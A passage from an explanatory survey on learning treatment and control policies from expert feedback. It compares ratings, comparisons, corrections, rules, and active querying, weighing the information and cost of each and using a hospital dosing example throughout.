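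In billiards, demonstrations did no better than the same number of relative labels. But 50 to 100 demonstrations were enough for the robot, probably because walking towards the goal is a simple strategy that usually works.

Relative feedback is also better suited to small corrections than to large ones. When the researchers rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93 to 72 per cent, and 500 labels raised it to 82. In a building very different from the training environment, feedback with no limit on the size of the corrections lowered the success rate from 68 to 61 per cent and raised the collision rate from 4 to 21 per cent. A doctor who says "a bit less" can help a policy that is nearly right, but a policy based on a mistaken view of the patient's condition may need a different kind of feedback.

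### Six kinds of feedback compared

Bits measure how many possibilities an answer can rule out, not how much the policy improves, which depends on the task and the learning method. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback by their effect on the final policy. It used ten simulated environments: six in which a jointed body learns to move, one with a robot arm and three with cars on a road.

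A program generated all the feedback from the true reward and from policies that were already good at each task. For each type, it produced 10,000 items:

- **Ratings** scored a stretch of up to 50 steps from 1 to 10, according to the reward it had earned.
- **Comparisons** named the better of two stretches, leaving out pairs that were nearly equal.
- **Corrections** paired a stretch with a better one by an expert policy that started from the same point.
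- **Demonstrations** used the expert's stretches by themselves.
- **Descriptions** gave a score to a group of similar situations and actions.
- **Descriptive preferences** named the better of two such groups.

The researchers trained a reward model on each set of feedback, then trained a policy on the predicted rewards. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best policies, though demonstrations were best in Swimmer, where a jointed body moves through a fluid. In three environments, some types of feedback produced policies as good as the expert's. In others, including Swimmer and Ant, all six types produced much worse policies than the true reward did.

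Of the six kinds of feedback, descriptions are the most similar to a vote on a group of situations, so their success is encouraging for the dosing example. But they had an advantage in the simulation, where the program sorted all the situations and actions into 10,000 groups and labeled each group with its exact average reward. A doctor could not state that number for even one group.

The ranking also changed with the amount of feedback. When there were few labels, comparisons lost less of their value than ratings and descriptions did. The test was somewhat unfair to descriptions, because the program deleted groups from the full set of 10,000 instead of sorting the situations again into fewer, broader groups. A hospital whose doctors can provide only a few labels should still be cautious about the overall ranking, which is based on far more.

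When the researchers added random errors to the underlying rewards, descriptions were the least affected. Moderate errors sometimes improved the policy, particularly with corrections, perhaps because the errors stopped the model from relying on very small differences between stretches.

A more accurate learned reward did not reliably lead to a better policy. In Ant, the learned reward closely matched the true one, but the policy still did poorly. In Humanoid, the match was weaker, but the policy came close to the expert's. The number of bits the learner gains about the reward is therefore a poor guide to how well it will act. Combining the feedback types by averaging all six reward models did as well as the best single type in one environment, but no better than the average single type in another.

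### Time, effort and pay

People judge fastest when they already know what they are looking at. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, asked judges to sort a program's movements into categories, including one for irrelevant behaviour. In one test, the program moved around a circular room with four target areas. The judges gave 400 labels in 12 sessions of a minute and a half, which is about 20 minutes in all, or 3 seconds per label.

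The judges were the researchers themselves. They saw each movement as a single picture of a path and chose from a short list, so a doctor reading an unfamiliar patient's record would be much slower. Their labels disagreed with the simulated teacher's 30 per cent of the time, partly because the two used different standards. With five categories, a perfect label carries up to 2.3 bits. That limit would fall to 0.84 bits if all the disagreements were human errors, spread evenly over the other four categories.

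Category labels still had an advantage over comparisons when there were many kinds of behaviour to learn. As the number of target areas rose from 2 to 16, a program trained on comparisons covered fewer and fewer of them, while one trained on labels still covered them fairly evenly. This test used simulated teachers, but the result makes sense because a label can single out any one of 17 categories, while the learner can learn about a category from a comparison only if the comparison involves that category.

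Other studies suggest longer times. For CueLearner, researchers gave 500 relative labels in under 40 minutes, or just under 5 seconds each, and the resulting policy guided a real robot through obstacle courses. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), participants gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons in a session planned to last about 45 minutes. That is about 54 seconds per item, including time for instructions and practice.

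Reading often takes up most of the expert's time. Suppose a doctor in the dosing example needs 30 seconds to read a record and 3 seconds to vote. Also naming the right dose might take another 3 seconds, which would add less than a tenth to the total time and raise the limit on what the learner can find out from 1 bit to 1.6. For the same reason, it is better to ask several questions about one patient before moving on to the next, as long as each answer adds some information.

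Interruptions also take up the doctor's time. If it takes the doctor 30 seconds to return to other work after each prompt, ten separate 3-second votes take five and a half minutes, while ten votes in one sitting take one minute. But long sittings can be tiring. If fatigue raises the doctor's error rate from one in ten to one in five, the information in each vote falls by about half, from 0.53 bits to 0.28.

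Researchers usually measure effort with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about things like mental demand, time pressure and frustration. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated stretches of behaviour and reported a low average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. In their 2024 framework, Metz and colleagues argue that demonstrations and descriptions require the most mental effort, and that answering a question is easier than looking for the right moment to comment. Coroiu and colleagues found no credible difference in workload between prompted and volunteered votes, but their sessions lasted 15 minutes at most and volunteered votes were less frequent. None of these studies measured the effort of a merge or a split.

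Expert time can be expensive. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. Rates vary greatly between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects job advertisements. On 4 December 2026, its median rates for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. These are advertised rates, so experts may earn different amounts.

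A 3-second vote from a doctor paid $300 an hour costs 25 cents. If the doctor is wrong one time in five, each bit of information costs at least 90 cents. If the doctor first spends 30 seconds reading the record, the vote costs $2.75 and each bit costs about $10. A cheaper expert who makes more mistakes may not save money. Someone who is wrong one time in three provides only 0.08 bits per vote, so the hospital would need more than three times as many votes to get the same information.

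### When judging a rule repays its cost

An expert can also vote on a rule that a program has drafted, which is quicker than writing one. Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2024), in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, studied how to divide a budget between judging rules and labelling single examples. Their tasks involved sorting texts, such as identifying spam or deciding whether a review was positive.

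In their system, INTERVAL, the expert first labels one text. The system then looks for patterns that this text shares with at least 100 others and presents one for the expert to accept or reject as a rule. For example, after the expert labels a news story "World", the system might suggest the rule that stories containing "prime minister" usually belong there too. The expert could accept this rule but reject one based on "international", which also appears in business news.

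The researchers gave each method the equivalent of 100 questions. The best labels-only method scored an average of 76.1 across six data sets, on a scale from 0 to 100 that reflects both false alarms and missed cases. INTERVAL scored 82.8 by splitting the budget equally between labels and rules. With 10 questions, INTERVAL scored 76.2, about the same as the labels-only method with 100.

These results assume that judging a rule takes as much effort as labelling a text. The researchers then raised the assumed effort per rule until the advantage disappeared. On average, this happened when a rule took 5.2 times as much effort as a label, but the break-even ratio ranged from 2 for a set of questions sorted by type to 9 for restaurant and business reviews. At the average ratio, the effort needed for 100 labels would cover only about 16 labels and 16 rule judgements. If a label took 3 seconds, the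 expert could spend about 16 seconds on each rule before the advantage disappeared.

Accepting or rejecting a rule gives the learner at most 1 bit, but one accepted rule labels a hundred or more texts. The rules don't have to be perfect, because the system combines them when it trains the final classifier. Still, in more than 1,000 combinations of rules and training methods on each data set, the accuracy of the rules mattered more than how many texts they covered. This gives a doctor a reason to prefer a narrow rule that is nearly always right over a broad one with many exceptions.

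Rules and labels also worked better together than separately. A version of INTERVAL that asked only about rules scored 78.2. Asking about up to five rules per text lowered the score from 82.8 to 82.1, because some of the extra rules were inaccurate or redundant.

The expert in these experiments was a program that could check each rule against the correct labels of all the texts it covered. A person would have to judge from experience and might accept "international" after thinking of a few stories that fit. The tasks also didn't involve sequences of decisions. In the dosing example, a correct rule could change which patients reach a given group later, so the break-even point might be quite different.

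### One careful rule or many quick votes

Suppose the doctor writes one of the 4,560 two-condition rules from scratch. To make the comparison with votes fair, assume that the rule is also wrong one time in five, and that when it is wrong, the right rule could be any of the others. The limit then falls from 12.2 bits to

$$\log_2 4560 - \left(0.72 + 0.2 \log_2 4559\right) \approx 9.0 \text{ bits}$$

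At 0.28 bits each, it takes at least 32 votes to convey as much information as the rule. If the learner can mostly predict the votes, for example because it is already 94 per cent sure, it takes about 138. The table shows how long these votes would take. Writing the rule is the better use of the doctor's time if it is quicker than voting.

| Time per vote, including reading | Votes on undecided cases | Votes the learner could mostly predict |
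|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.6 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 16 minutes | 69 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 32 minutes | 138 minutes |

If a rule takes ten minutes to write and the learner is undecided, votes are better when each takes less than about 18 seconds. Quick votes by someone who knows the material well are therefore better than a carefully written rule, but the rule is usually better when a doctor has to read a patient's record for each vote. At $300 an hour, the rule costs $50, while 32 votes cost about $8 at 3 seconds each and $81 at 30 seconds each.

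The comparison overstates how much votes tell the learner, because later votes on the same question add less information than the first. It also overstates how much a rule tells the learner, because it treats all 4,560 rules as equally likely, when many make no medical sense and others are in every textbook. The choice of questions can move the break-even point a long way, since limiting questions to undecided cases keeps the learner in the middle column.

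The best kind of feedback also depends on what the expert is teaching and how long the learner will use it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites experiments in which language taught complex concepts better than demonstrations did. It also cites work suggesting that instructions are more efficient when the learner will use them briefly, and descriptions when it will use them for longer. A doctor who wants to change one dose should probably just correct it, but explaining the correction may be worth the extra minutes if the policy will guide treatment for years.

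### Feedback from ordinary work

A hospital can also collect feedback without asking for it. Clinicians have to respond to a program's treatment recommendations anyway, and the program can record whether they accept, change or reject each one. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose training on these responses in *Learning from Disagreement*. They work at Altitude, a company that uses such a system for patients with chronic diseases, and have not yet reported tests of the method.

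The main advantage of this kind of feedback is its volume. Singh and colleagues estimate, for illustration, that a clinician with 200 patients would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week. At that rate, fifty clinicians would produce at least 500,000 records in six months with almost no extra work.

A changed recommendation is the most informative response. If the program suggests one dose and the clinician prescribes a slightly lower one, the change shows which dose the clinician prefers and that the program's suggestion was only slightly too high. This is relative feedback that includes the size of the correction. A rejection is also useful if the program has access to what the clinician did instead.

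Acceptances often carry much less information. Singh and colleagues describe an inexperienced clinician who accepts 95 per cent of all recommendations. Each response could carry at most 0.29 bits, so 500 responses a week would carry at most 143 bits. If the clinician accepts without reading, the responses carry no information, but the records look the same. A doctor who had agreed to review the recommendations would at least have looked at them.

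The reason for a response is missing too. Singh and colleagues list five reasons for overriding a recommendation, and each calls for a different change to the system:

| Why the clinician overrode the recommendation | What the system should change |
|---|---|
| They knew something that was not in the record | The information it collects about patients |
| They had the same information but disagreed | Its estimate of the best treatment |
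| They agreed but lacked the time or staff | Nothing, so it should leave the case out |
| A local protocol required something else | Its information about the clinic's rules |
| They lacked the skill or confidence to carry it out | Its estimate of the clinician's skill, and perhaps the support it offers |

The last reason can make a system drop good advice. Suppose a program correctly recommends a heart-failure drug, but 35 of 50 clinicians have little experience starting it and refer their patients to a cardiologist instead. A learner that counts each override as a downvote would score the recommendation as bad. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues would give more weight to clinicians with greater skill in the relevant area. The system would alternate between estimating each clinician's skill and estimating the best treatment.

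This solution is partly circular, as they acknowledge. The system rates clinicians' skill by how well its current model predicts their responses, so an expert who rightly disagrees with the model may get a low rating. The proposed check is to compare the final model with patient outcomes. But patients whose doctors overrode the program may already have been sicker, so the check would need statistical methods that separate the effect of the treatment from the reasons for choosing it.

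Asking for the reason would be simpler. If the five reasons were equally common, one more click would provide up to 2.3 bits, more than the override alone. The click would take a few seconds, and the hospital could limit the question to overrides, when the clinician has already thought about the patient. Busy clinicians might click whichever reason is listed first, so the real gain would be smaller.

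Even a perfect record of responses covers only the recommendations that clinicians saw. Suppose the clinicians in one organization have learned to refer too few patients to cardiologists. They reject the program's referrals, so it makes fewer of them and eventually stops. The override rate falls and the program appears to be working well, but patients who need a cardiologist no longer get a recommendation to see one. Singh and colleagues suggest that the program should occasionally show recommendations it has come to rate poorly, and that someone should track those it has stopped making.

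## Which of the model's outputs should the expert be asked about?

A doctor with time for 20 questions will never see most of a policy's recommendations, so it matters which ones the questions cover. In active querying, the learner chooses the questions. A learner that does this can need far fewer questions in simple problems, but the evidence from more realistic problems is mixed, and random questions have sometimes worked just as well.

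### Searching for a cut-off

Suppose a hospital lists 1,000 patients from lowest to highest blood pressure. The doctor thinks everyone below a certain point needs fluid and nobody above it does, and the learner has to find that point. It first asks whether patient 500 needs fluid. If the doctor says yes, the cut-off must be at a higher pressure, so the learner asks about patient 750 next. Each answer halves the remaining possibilities. The cut-off could be in 1,001 places, and ten questions can distinguish up to 1,024, so ten are always enough.

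A learner that asks about random patients can be sure of the cut-off only once it has asked about the patients just above and just below it. After 700 questions, the chance that it has done so is 49 per cent. Seven chosen questions narrow the cut-off to at most eight places, while it takes more than 200 random questions on average to get that close. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives the general rule that log₂ *m* + 1 chosen questions do as well as *m* random ones.

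This calculation assumes that a single measurement with one cut-off decides the matter and that the doctor is always right. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes that savings on this scale typically appear only for fairly simple rules and favourable kinds of noise. According to *Active Learning* (2020), with two or more measurements, a model that chooses its questions needs about as many in the worst case as one that asks at random.

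Halving can fail even with a single measurement. Suppose that only ten patients, next to each other somewhere on the list, need a different dose. If patient 500 is not one of them, the expert's answer doesn't show whether to look higher or lower. The learner has to find one of the ten before halving helps, which takes 91 random questions on average.

Wrong answers are a bigger problem, because the search never returns to the half it has discarded. If the doctor errs one time in five, the chance of ten right answers in a row is only 11 per cent. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) describes asking several times at each midpoint and averaging the answers. Asking 11 times at each of the ten midpoints takes 110 questions and finds the right cut-off 89 per cent of the time. Any reliable method would need at least about 36 questions, since each answer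 carries at most 0.28 bits of information and the learner needs about 10 bits. *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (2013) gives a similar result for other kinds of rules. Noise multiplies the number of questions, but that number still grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules.

Repeating a question helps only if the errors in the answers are independent. A doctor who gets a question wrong will probably give the same wrong answer if asked 11 times, so the hospital would need to ask several doctors or ask about several similar patients.

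The doctor is also likely to make more mistakes near the cut-off, which is where halving concentrates the questions. If the doctor's answers get steadily closer to a coin toss as the patients approach the cut-off, the error rates in *An Analysis of Active Learning With Uniform Feature Noise* (2015) imply that locating it ten times as precisely takes about 100 times as many chosen questions, or 1,000 times as many random ones. Choosing the questions still helps, but much less than it would if the doctor made no mistakes.

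### How learners score possible questions

Most policies don't have a single cut-off to search for, so learners score the possible questions and ask the one with the highest score.

The simplest score is policy entropy, the uncertainty *H* from the previous section applied to the policy's action probabilities. A policy split 50/50 between two doses has an entropy of 1 bit, and one split 90/10 has 0.47 bits. The learner can query the expert about the situation with the highest entropy, as RAEL does, or whenever entropy passes a threshold.

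Another method is to train several policies, for example on different samples of the records, and ask where they disagree. Niu and Gu (2020), in *Active Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, measure disagreement in a situation *s* by adding up the squared distances between each policy's output and the average output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\pi_i(s) - \bar{\pi}(s)\right]^2$$

Expected information gain is the learner's uncertainty about how the expert will answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain even if the right policy were known. The table shows the calculation for two policies that the learner rates as equally likely to match the doctor's opinion.

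| Chance that the doctor prefers the low dose, under each policy | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty that would remain | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 90% and 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 100% and 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Entropy is the same in all three rows, but the first row's question is useless because both policies predict a 50/50 answer, so the answer cannot favour either policy. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found an extreme case, in which an earlier selection method could produce a question comparing an option with itself. Information gain gives that question the lowest possible score, and also avoids questions that are too hard for the person to answer reliably.

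None of these scores accounts for how often a situation occurs. Suppose the dosing policy is split 50/50 for group C, which has 5 of the 60 patients, and 90/10 for group B, which has 18. Using entropy alone, the learner would ask about C first. Multiplying entropy by the group's share of patients gives 0.08 for C and 0.14 for B, so the learner would ask about B first. But this weighting makes the learner ask less about rare situations, which have the fewest records, so the hospital may want to add a weight for how much harm a mistake would do.

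### Choosing between a vote, a merge and a split

The learner can also choose what kind of question to ask. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proposes picking the type of feedback with the greatest expected information gain. In its experiment, demonstrations were very informative at first but soon added little, while comparisons gave less information each time but more in the end. No type is always best, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* describes a simple environment where changing a few settings reverses which of the two is more informative.

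Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let a learner choose both the situation and the format. Their robots had to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. The learner first sorts situations into groups. In each round, it takes more questions from groups where its last predictions were most wrong, but at least one from every group. It then scores each format, such as approving an action or correcting it:

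$$\frac{\text{information gain} \times \text{chance of an answer}}{\text{cost}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}}$$

Here *t* is the number of the current round and *n* is how many times the person has answered in that format. The second term gives rarely used formats another chance. (The paper's formula divides by the information gain, but this contradicts its text, which favours informative formats.)

In four simulated tasks, this method caused about as much damage as the alternatives, or less. The alternatives included always using the least demanding format and asking about random situations. However, in a city-navigation task, the robot's average travel cost was 49, compared with 36 for one that ignored side effects. A fixed order of formats is risky, because asking for demonstrations before corrections worked better in one task and worse in another. Anand and Saisubramanian assumed that feedback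 was always accurate, and they did not include merges or splits.

Their scoring method could be extended to merges and splits. For a merge, the learner could look for two groups whose records are hard to tell apart and whose merger would change a recommended dose. For a split, it could look for a group where the doctor has upvoted a dose for some patients and downvoted it for others. It could then estimate how many lives each answer would save per minute of the doctor's time. The numbers below are invented, and each question concerns a fifth of all patients.

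| Question | Chance that the answer changes the dose | Gain in survival if it does | Doctor's time | Expected lives saved per 1,000 patients, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the high dose right for group A? | 40% | 5 points | 30 seconds | 8 |
| Should C and D be one group? | 25% | 10 points | 2 minutes | 2.5 |
| Does group E need a split? | 30% | 10 points | 3 minutes | 2 |

The learner would ask for the vote first. If the answer leaves only a 5 per cent chance that another vote on group A would change the dose, the score for asking again falls to 1 life per minute, and the learner would ask about the merge next. A question about two equally good doses scores zero, because changing the dose would not save anyone. However, the learner has to estimate the gains from the same sparse records that made it uncertain.

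### Asking for advice about unclear demonstrations

Kunapuli and colleagues' method, described earlier, infers a reward from demonstrations and from advice that the expert writes in advance. *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Odom and Natarajan, 2016) adapts this method so that the learner asks for the advice. The resulting method, ADVISE, is unrelated to the Advise algorithm for combining votes.

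The learner begins by grouping situations in which the demonstrator acted similarly. The idea is that people make the same mistake in similar situations, so that a driver who rolls through one stop sign will probably roll through most of them. The learner then gives each situation *s* an uncertainty score:

$$U(s) = w\,F(s) + (1 - w)\,G(s)$$

*F* is the entropy of the demonstrator's actions in that situation and *G* is the entropy of the learned policy. The weight *w* sets the balance between them. The learner needs both because it can be unsure about the reward and still know what to do, since many different rewards lead to the same policy. It averages the scores within each group, presents the most uncertain group to the expert, and asks which actions to prefer and which to avoid there. After each answer, it infers a new reward and updates the scores. (The paper defines a group's score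 as an average, but its algorithm adds up the scores instead, which would favour large groups.)

Odom and Natarajan tested this on a grid with obstacles, a sailing task and a pair of traffic lights, with demonstrators who made systematic mistakes in certain situations. The learner improved faster when it asked about whole groups of situations than when it asked about one at a time. More advice about randomly selected situations did not improve results. In a fourth test, where a drone had to fly past a series of waypoints and 40 per cent of the demonstrations were noisy, advice about groups made the drone more reliable, but the researchers compared it only with no advice.

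The method depends on grouping situations well. On the grid, the most common best action in a group was right for 94 per cent of situations, but with the traffic lights it was right for only 70 per cent. When the researchers deliberately moved situations into the wrong groups, performance fell. A doctor who could ask for a split might correct such groups, but the simulated expert in these tests, which was always right, could only give the best advice for each group as it stood.

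### When better experts gave worse results

*Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (Seraj, Meng and Sylvain, 2025) tested the entropy threshold with experts of varying accuracy. In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees a situation, picks an action, finds out the reward for that action only, and moves on to an unrelated situation. In these tests, the actions were labels for items in standard data sets.

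Before each choice, the learner calculated the entropy of its policy and consulted a simulated expert if the entropy was above a threshold. The expert either recommended an action, which the learner took, or penalised the learner if its own choice was not on the expert's list. The learner consulted the expert on fewer than 30 per cent of steps and did better than two existing methods, TAMER and EE-Net. This shows that occasional expert feedback is useful, but not that using entropy to decide when to ask works better than asking at random.

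More accurate experts did not always give better results. The table shows one learner's regret on the Delicious data set. Regret is the reward the learner missed by not always taking the best action, so lower numbers are better.

| Expert's accuracy | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert recommends an action | 111 | 134 | 175 | 137 |
| Expert penalises other actions | 101 | 119 | 127 | 140 |

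With both kinds of feedback, the learner did best with the expert who was wrong four times out of five. On the other two data sets, the expert's accuracy made little difference in the results Seraj and colleagues list. They suggest that a learner who always follows a good expert stops trying other actions, while random advice forces it to explore. The inaccurate expert's advantage appeared mainly at low thresholds, when the learner asked often. This fits their explanation, but they did not test it separately.

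If a learner needs more variety than good doctors' decisions provide, its designers can add exploration in a simulator or among doses that doctors consider equally safe.

### Asking about decisions that change the outcome

High entropy can also mean that a decision doesn't matter. *SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) addresses this by looking at where each choice leads. It improves language-model agents that carry out tasks in several steps, such as querying a database or crafting items in a game.

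The agent attempts each training task eight times. The system finds points where different attempts reached the same situation but took different actions, ignoring actions that only one attempt took. It then scores each point by how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the task's final state. If four attempts chose one action and four chose another, and the two groups ended in different states, the score is 1 bit. If all eight ended in the same state, the score is 0, although the entropy of the choice is 1 bit in both cases. The score can be positive even when every attempt fails, because different wrong endings also count. A score based on success would be zero on those tasks, which are where an agent most needs help.

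The system picks the highest-scoring decision from each task and sends them to the expert together. The expert looks for common mistakes and writes one general rule of two to four lines, plus a description of the mistake it should prevent, instead of correcting each decision. In the crafting game, the system collected 49 decisions, 20 of them from tasks the agent had failed every time. The resulting rule included checking for all the ingredients before crafting and never repeating a command more than twice in a row. This is halfway between active feedback and a prior rule, because the expert writes a rule but has seen what the agent gets wrong.

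During testing, the agent first attempts each task without the rule. If it fails and a check finds the mistake the rule describes, it tries again with the rule. This prevents the rule from spoiling attempts that would have succeeded without it. Across four types of task and four agent models, the average success rate rose by 8.3 percentage points after one round of questions. It rose by 11.7 points in the best of ten rounds, but picking the best round afterwards overstates the gain.

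The "expert" was Claude Opus, a stronger language model, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would write equally good rules. Liu and colleagues estimate that a person could read the 49 decisions in minutes. The rest of the method would be harder to use in a hospital, which cannot treat the same patient eight times to find the decisive choice, or wait for a treatment to fail before applying the rule. The hospital would therefore need a good simulator.

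### Chosen questions compared with random ones

Liu and colleagues also compared their score with other ways of selecting decisions. In an early test with eight combinations of task and model, selecting by their score raised success by 12.5 points on average, compared with 8.2 for random selection and 6.8 for entropy. Entropy probably did worse than random selection because it favoured choices that varied a lot but led to the same result.

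The advantage disappeared in the final version of the system. After one round, all four selection methods tested, including random selection, gave gains of 6.6 to 7.6 points, and the differences were not significant. When one mistake is very common, any sample of decisions reveals it, so the expert writes much the same rule. Sending the expert more decisions did not always help. In one comparison, the top quarter of decisions gave a gain of 9.2 points and the top half gave 6.8, perhaps because the more varied set made the rule less focused.

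Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found a similar result for language models trained on comparisons with DPO. The model being trained wrote several replies to each prompt, and an AI judge chose the better of two. One version used active selection, choosing prompts with high entropy and then the pairs of replies that the model scored most differently. The other picked pairs at random. Active selection gave no consistent advantage and made each cycle take about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was stability. In some tests of one small model, random selection caused a severe loss of general ability in certain runs, while active selection avoided this.

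Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The method's second step favoured pairs that the model could already rank easily, so other methods might do better.

Niu and Gu tested their disagreement score with five human teachers, who guided a simulated robot through a maze by showing it where to go next. When each attempt started where several policies disagreed most, the robot learned less well than it did from ordinary starting positions, and the participants found the teaching more physically demanding. The sample is very small, but the result shows that a question can be informative in theory and still be a poor use of a teacher's effort.

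Using a rule to select questions, instead of picking them at random, is likely to help most with rare problems. Twenty random questions are almost certain to include a mistake that affects 30 per cent of cases, but have only an 18 per cent chance of including one that affects 1 per cent. However, a selection rule finds a rare mistake only if it gives that mistake a high score.

### Confident mistakes

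A policy can be wrong without being uncertain, and sparse data make this likely. Suppose four patients in group C received the low dose and one received the high dose. The true survival rates are 60 per cent with the low dose and 30 per cent with the high dose. There is about a one in four chance that the patient on the high dose survived and at least one of the others died. The high dose then has the better record, with a survival rate of 100 per cent. If the policy gives a high probability to that dose, its entropy is low and the learner won't query the expert about group C.

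Training several policies on random samples of the records can expose this kind of mistake. If each policy gets five records drawn with replacement from the five in group C, about a third of the policies will be trained without the high-dose patient's record, so they may recommend something else. Another remedy is to add one imaginary record for each action before calculating entropy, a standard technique that Odom and Natarajan suggest for their demonstrations. If a group's only record shows the high dose, this raises the entropy of the recorded actions from 0 to 1.5 bits.

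Neither remedy works when the records contain the same mistake many times. If 20 records all show the high dose, the imaginary records raise the entropy to only 0.51 bits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in SynAct, which can miss a mistake that the agent makes consistently.

The problem can also sustain itself, because a learner that doesn't query the expert gets no evidence that it should have. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) studies this in LEAQI, a system that labels the words in a text. When a label is uncertain, LEAQI can use a free but unreliable source, such as a small dictionary, or query an expert. A second model predicts whether the expert would disagree with the free source. If that model wrongly predicts agreement, LEAQI accepts the bad label and never gets the expert label that would correct the model.

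Brantley and colleagues therefore added random checks. Even when the model predicts agreement, LEAQI sometimes asks the expert anyway, with a basic probability of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m + 1}{t}}$$

where *t* is the number of earlier checks on that type of label and *m* is the number of mistakes they revealed. After 100 checks and 3 mistakes, the probability is 20 per cent. After 400 checks and still only 3 mistakes, it falls to 10 per cent. LEAQI also adjusts this for very common labels. In two of three tasks, removing the random checks made the system learn faster at first but end up substantially less accurate. In the third, it made little difference. The expert in these tests was a program that always knew the right label.

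A hospital could set aside part of its query budget for similar audits. If the policy is confidently wrong about 2 per cent of patients, the hospital would have to ask about 149 randomly chosen patients to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Anand and Saisubramanian take at least one patient from every group, which would require only six questions for the six groups in the dosing example. But one patient may not reveal a mistake that affects only part of a group.

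The doctor can also look for mistakes without being asked. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) compares an expert who only answers questions with one who can also search for cases that the learner gets wrong. For some problems, the second expert can be exponentially more useful. In the earlier example of ten unusual patients among 1,000, it took 91 random questions on average to find one of them. A doctor who knows about these patients could point to one immediately, and the learner could then find both ends of the group by halving, with at most 20 more questions. The theory assumes that the expert can always find a mistake if there is one. In practice, the hospital would have to give doctors the time and freedom to browse the policy's recommendations.

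## Does feedback improve policies learned from noisy or sparse trajectories?

In most experiments, a policy improves when an expert, real or simulated, judges or corrects it during training. It is much less certain whether this feedback helps more than rules written beforehand, because very few researchers have compared the two on the same task. The medical evidence is weaker still, since researchers usually have to judge a new treatment policy from the records of patients whose doctors were not following it.

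### Advice before and during training in two video games

The closest direct comparison is Golivand and colleagues' test of RAEL on two Atari games. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. RAEL describes each screen as a list of facts, such as "the player is on a ladder", and learns a value for each action from those facts.

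RAEL queries the expert about the states where its policy is most uncertain. The expert names the preferred actions and can say which facts matter. RAEL applies the advice on every screen where those facts hold.

In later training, when a state fits a stored piece of advice, RAEL follows the advice with a set probability. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest value or, occasionally, a random one. The designers can lower the probability of following advice over time, which lets the program move away from bad advice. When RAEL follows advice, it raises the value of the advised action to at least a small margin above the alternatives. For example, if the advised action has a value of 2, the best alternative has a value of 3 and the margin is 0.1, the advised action's value becomes 3.1.

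The limit was three questions in Kangaroo and five in Seaquest. The researchers then counted how many rules from a reference list each policy followed.

| Type of advice | Kangaroo, no enemy | Kangaroo with a monkey | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% | 21% |
| Prior rule | 100% | 25% | Not tested |
| Prior rule and reward shaping | 67% | 25% | Not tested |
| On request, actions only | Not tested | 75% | 44% |
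| On request, with the relevant facts | Not tested | 100% | 75% |

The prior rule was to go up whenever the player is on a ladder. The researchers applied it by raising the value of going up, and the program began to climb down ladders so that it could climb them again. Suppose, for example, that standing at the top of a ladder is worth 6, and the rule has raised the value of going up from the ladder to 8. With a discount factor of 0.95, stepping back onto the ladder seems to be worth 7.6, so the program climbs down. The blood-pressure bonus in the dosing example produced a loop in the same way.

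The scores do not show this damage clearly. In the game without an enemy, the policy still followed all three reference rules when given the ladder rule alone, and followed only two when the researchers added reward shaping. RAEL also raises the values of advised actions, so asking for advice during training does not in itself prevent loops.

The results favour advice on request, but the comparison is small and uneven. The reference list for Kangaroo with a monkey had only four rules, so the gap between 25 and 100 per cent is three rules in one game. The single prior rule did not mention the monkey, whereas the expert who answered questions saw game states that included it and could give three answers. A fairer test would give both experts the same time on the same version of the game, and let the one giving rules in advance write as many as the time allowed.

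GPT-5 wrote the reference rules, so the scores measure agreement with a language model's account of good play. An expert's answer that names the relevant facts is itself a rule, so if the three answers matched the three missing rules, a perfect score would show mainly that RAEL had stored them.

After 300,000 training steps, the system scored 110 points in Seaquest with advice that included the relevant facts, and 40 with advice about actions alone. In Kangaroo the scores were much closer, at 55 and 51. Three rival systems scored nothing in Kangaroo and at most 20 in Seaquest, but they had no expert, and systems of this kind often need millions of steps. The researchers also simplified the games by removing threats such as thrown coconuts and missiles, and they do not say whether the expert was a person or a program.

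### Sparse corrections from imperfect labellers

The RAEL researchers did not test what happened when the expert's few answers were poor. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) combines two sources of guidance that can both be wrong. One is a proxy reward, which only roughly expresses what the designers want. The other is a labeller who watches short stretches of the program's behaviour and can replace an action with one they consider better, which works like a downvote that also supplies an alternative.

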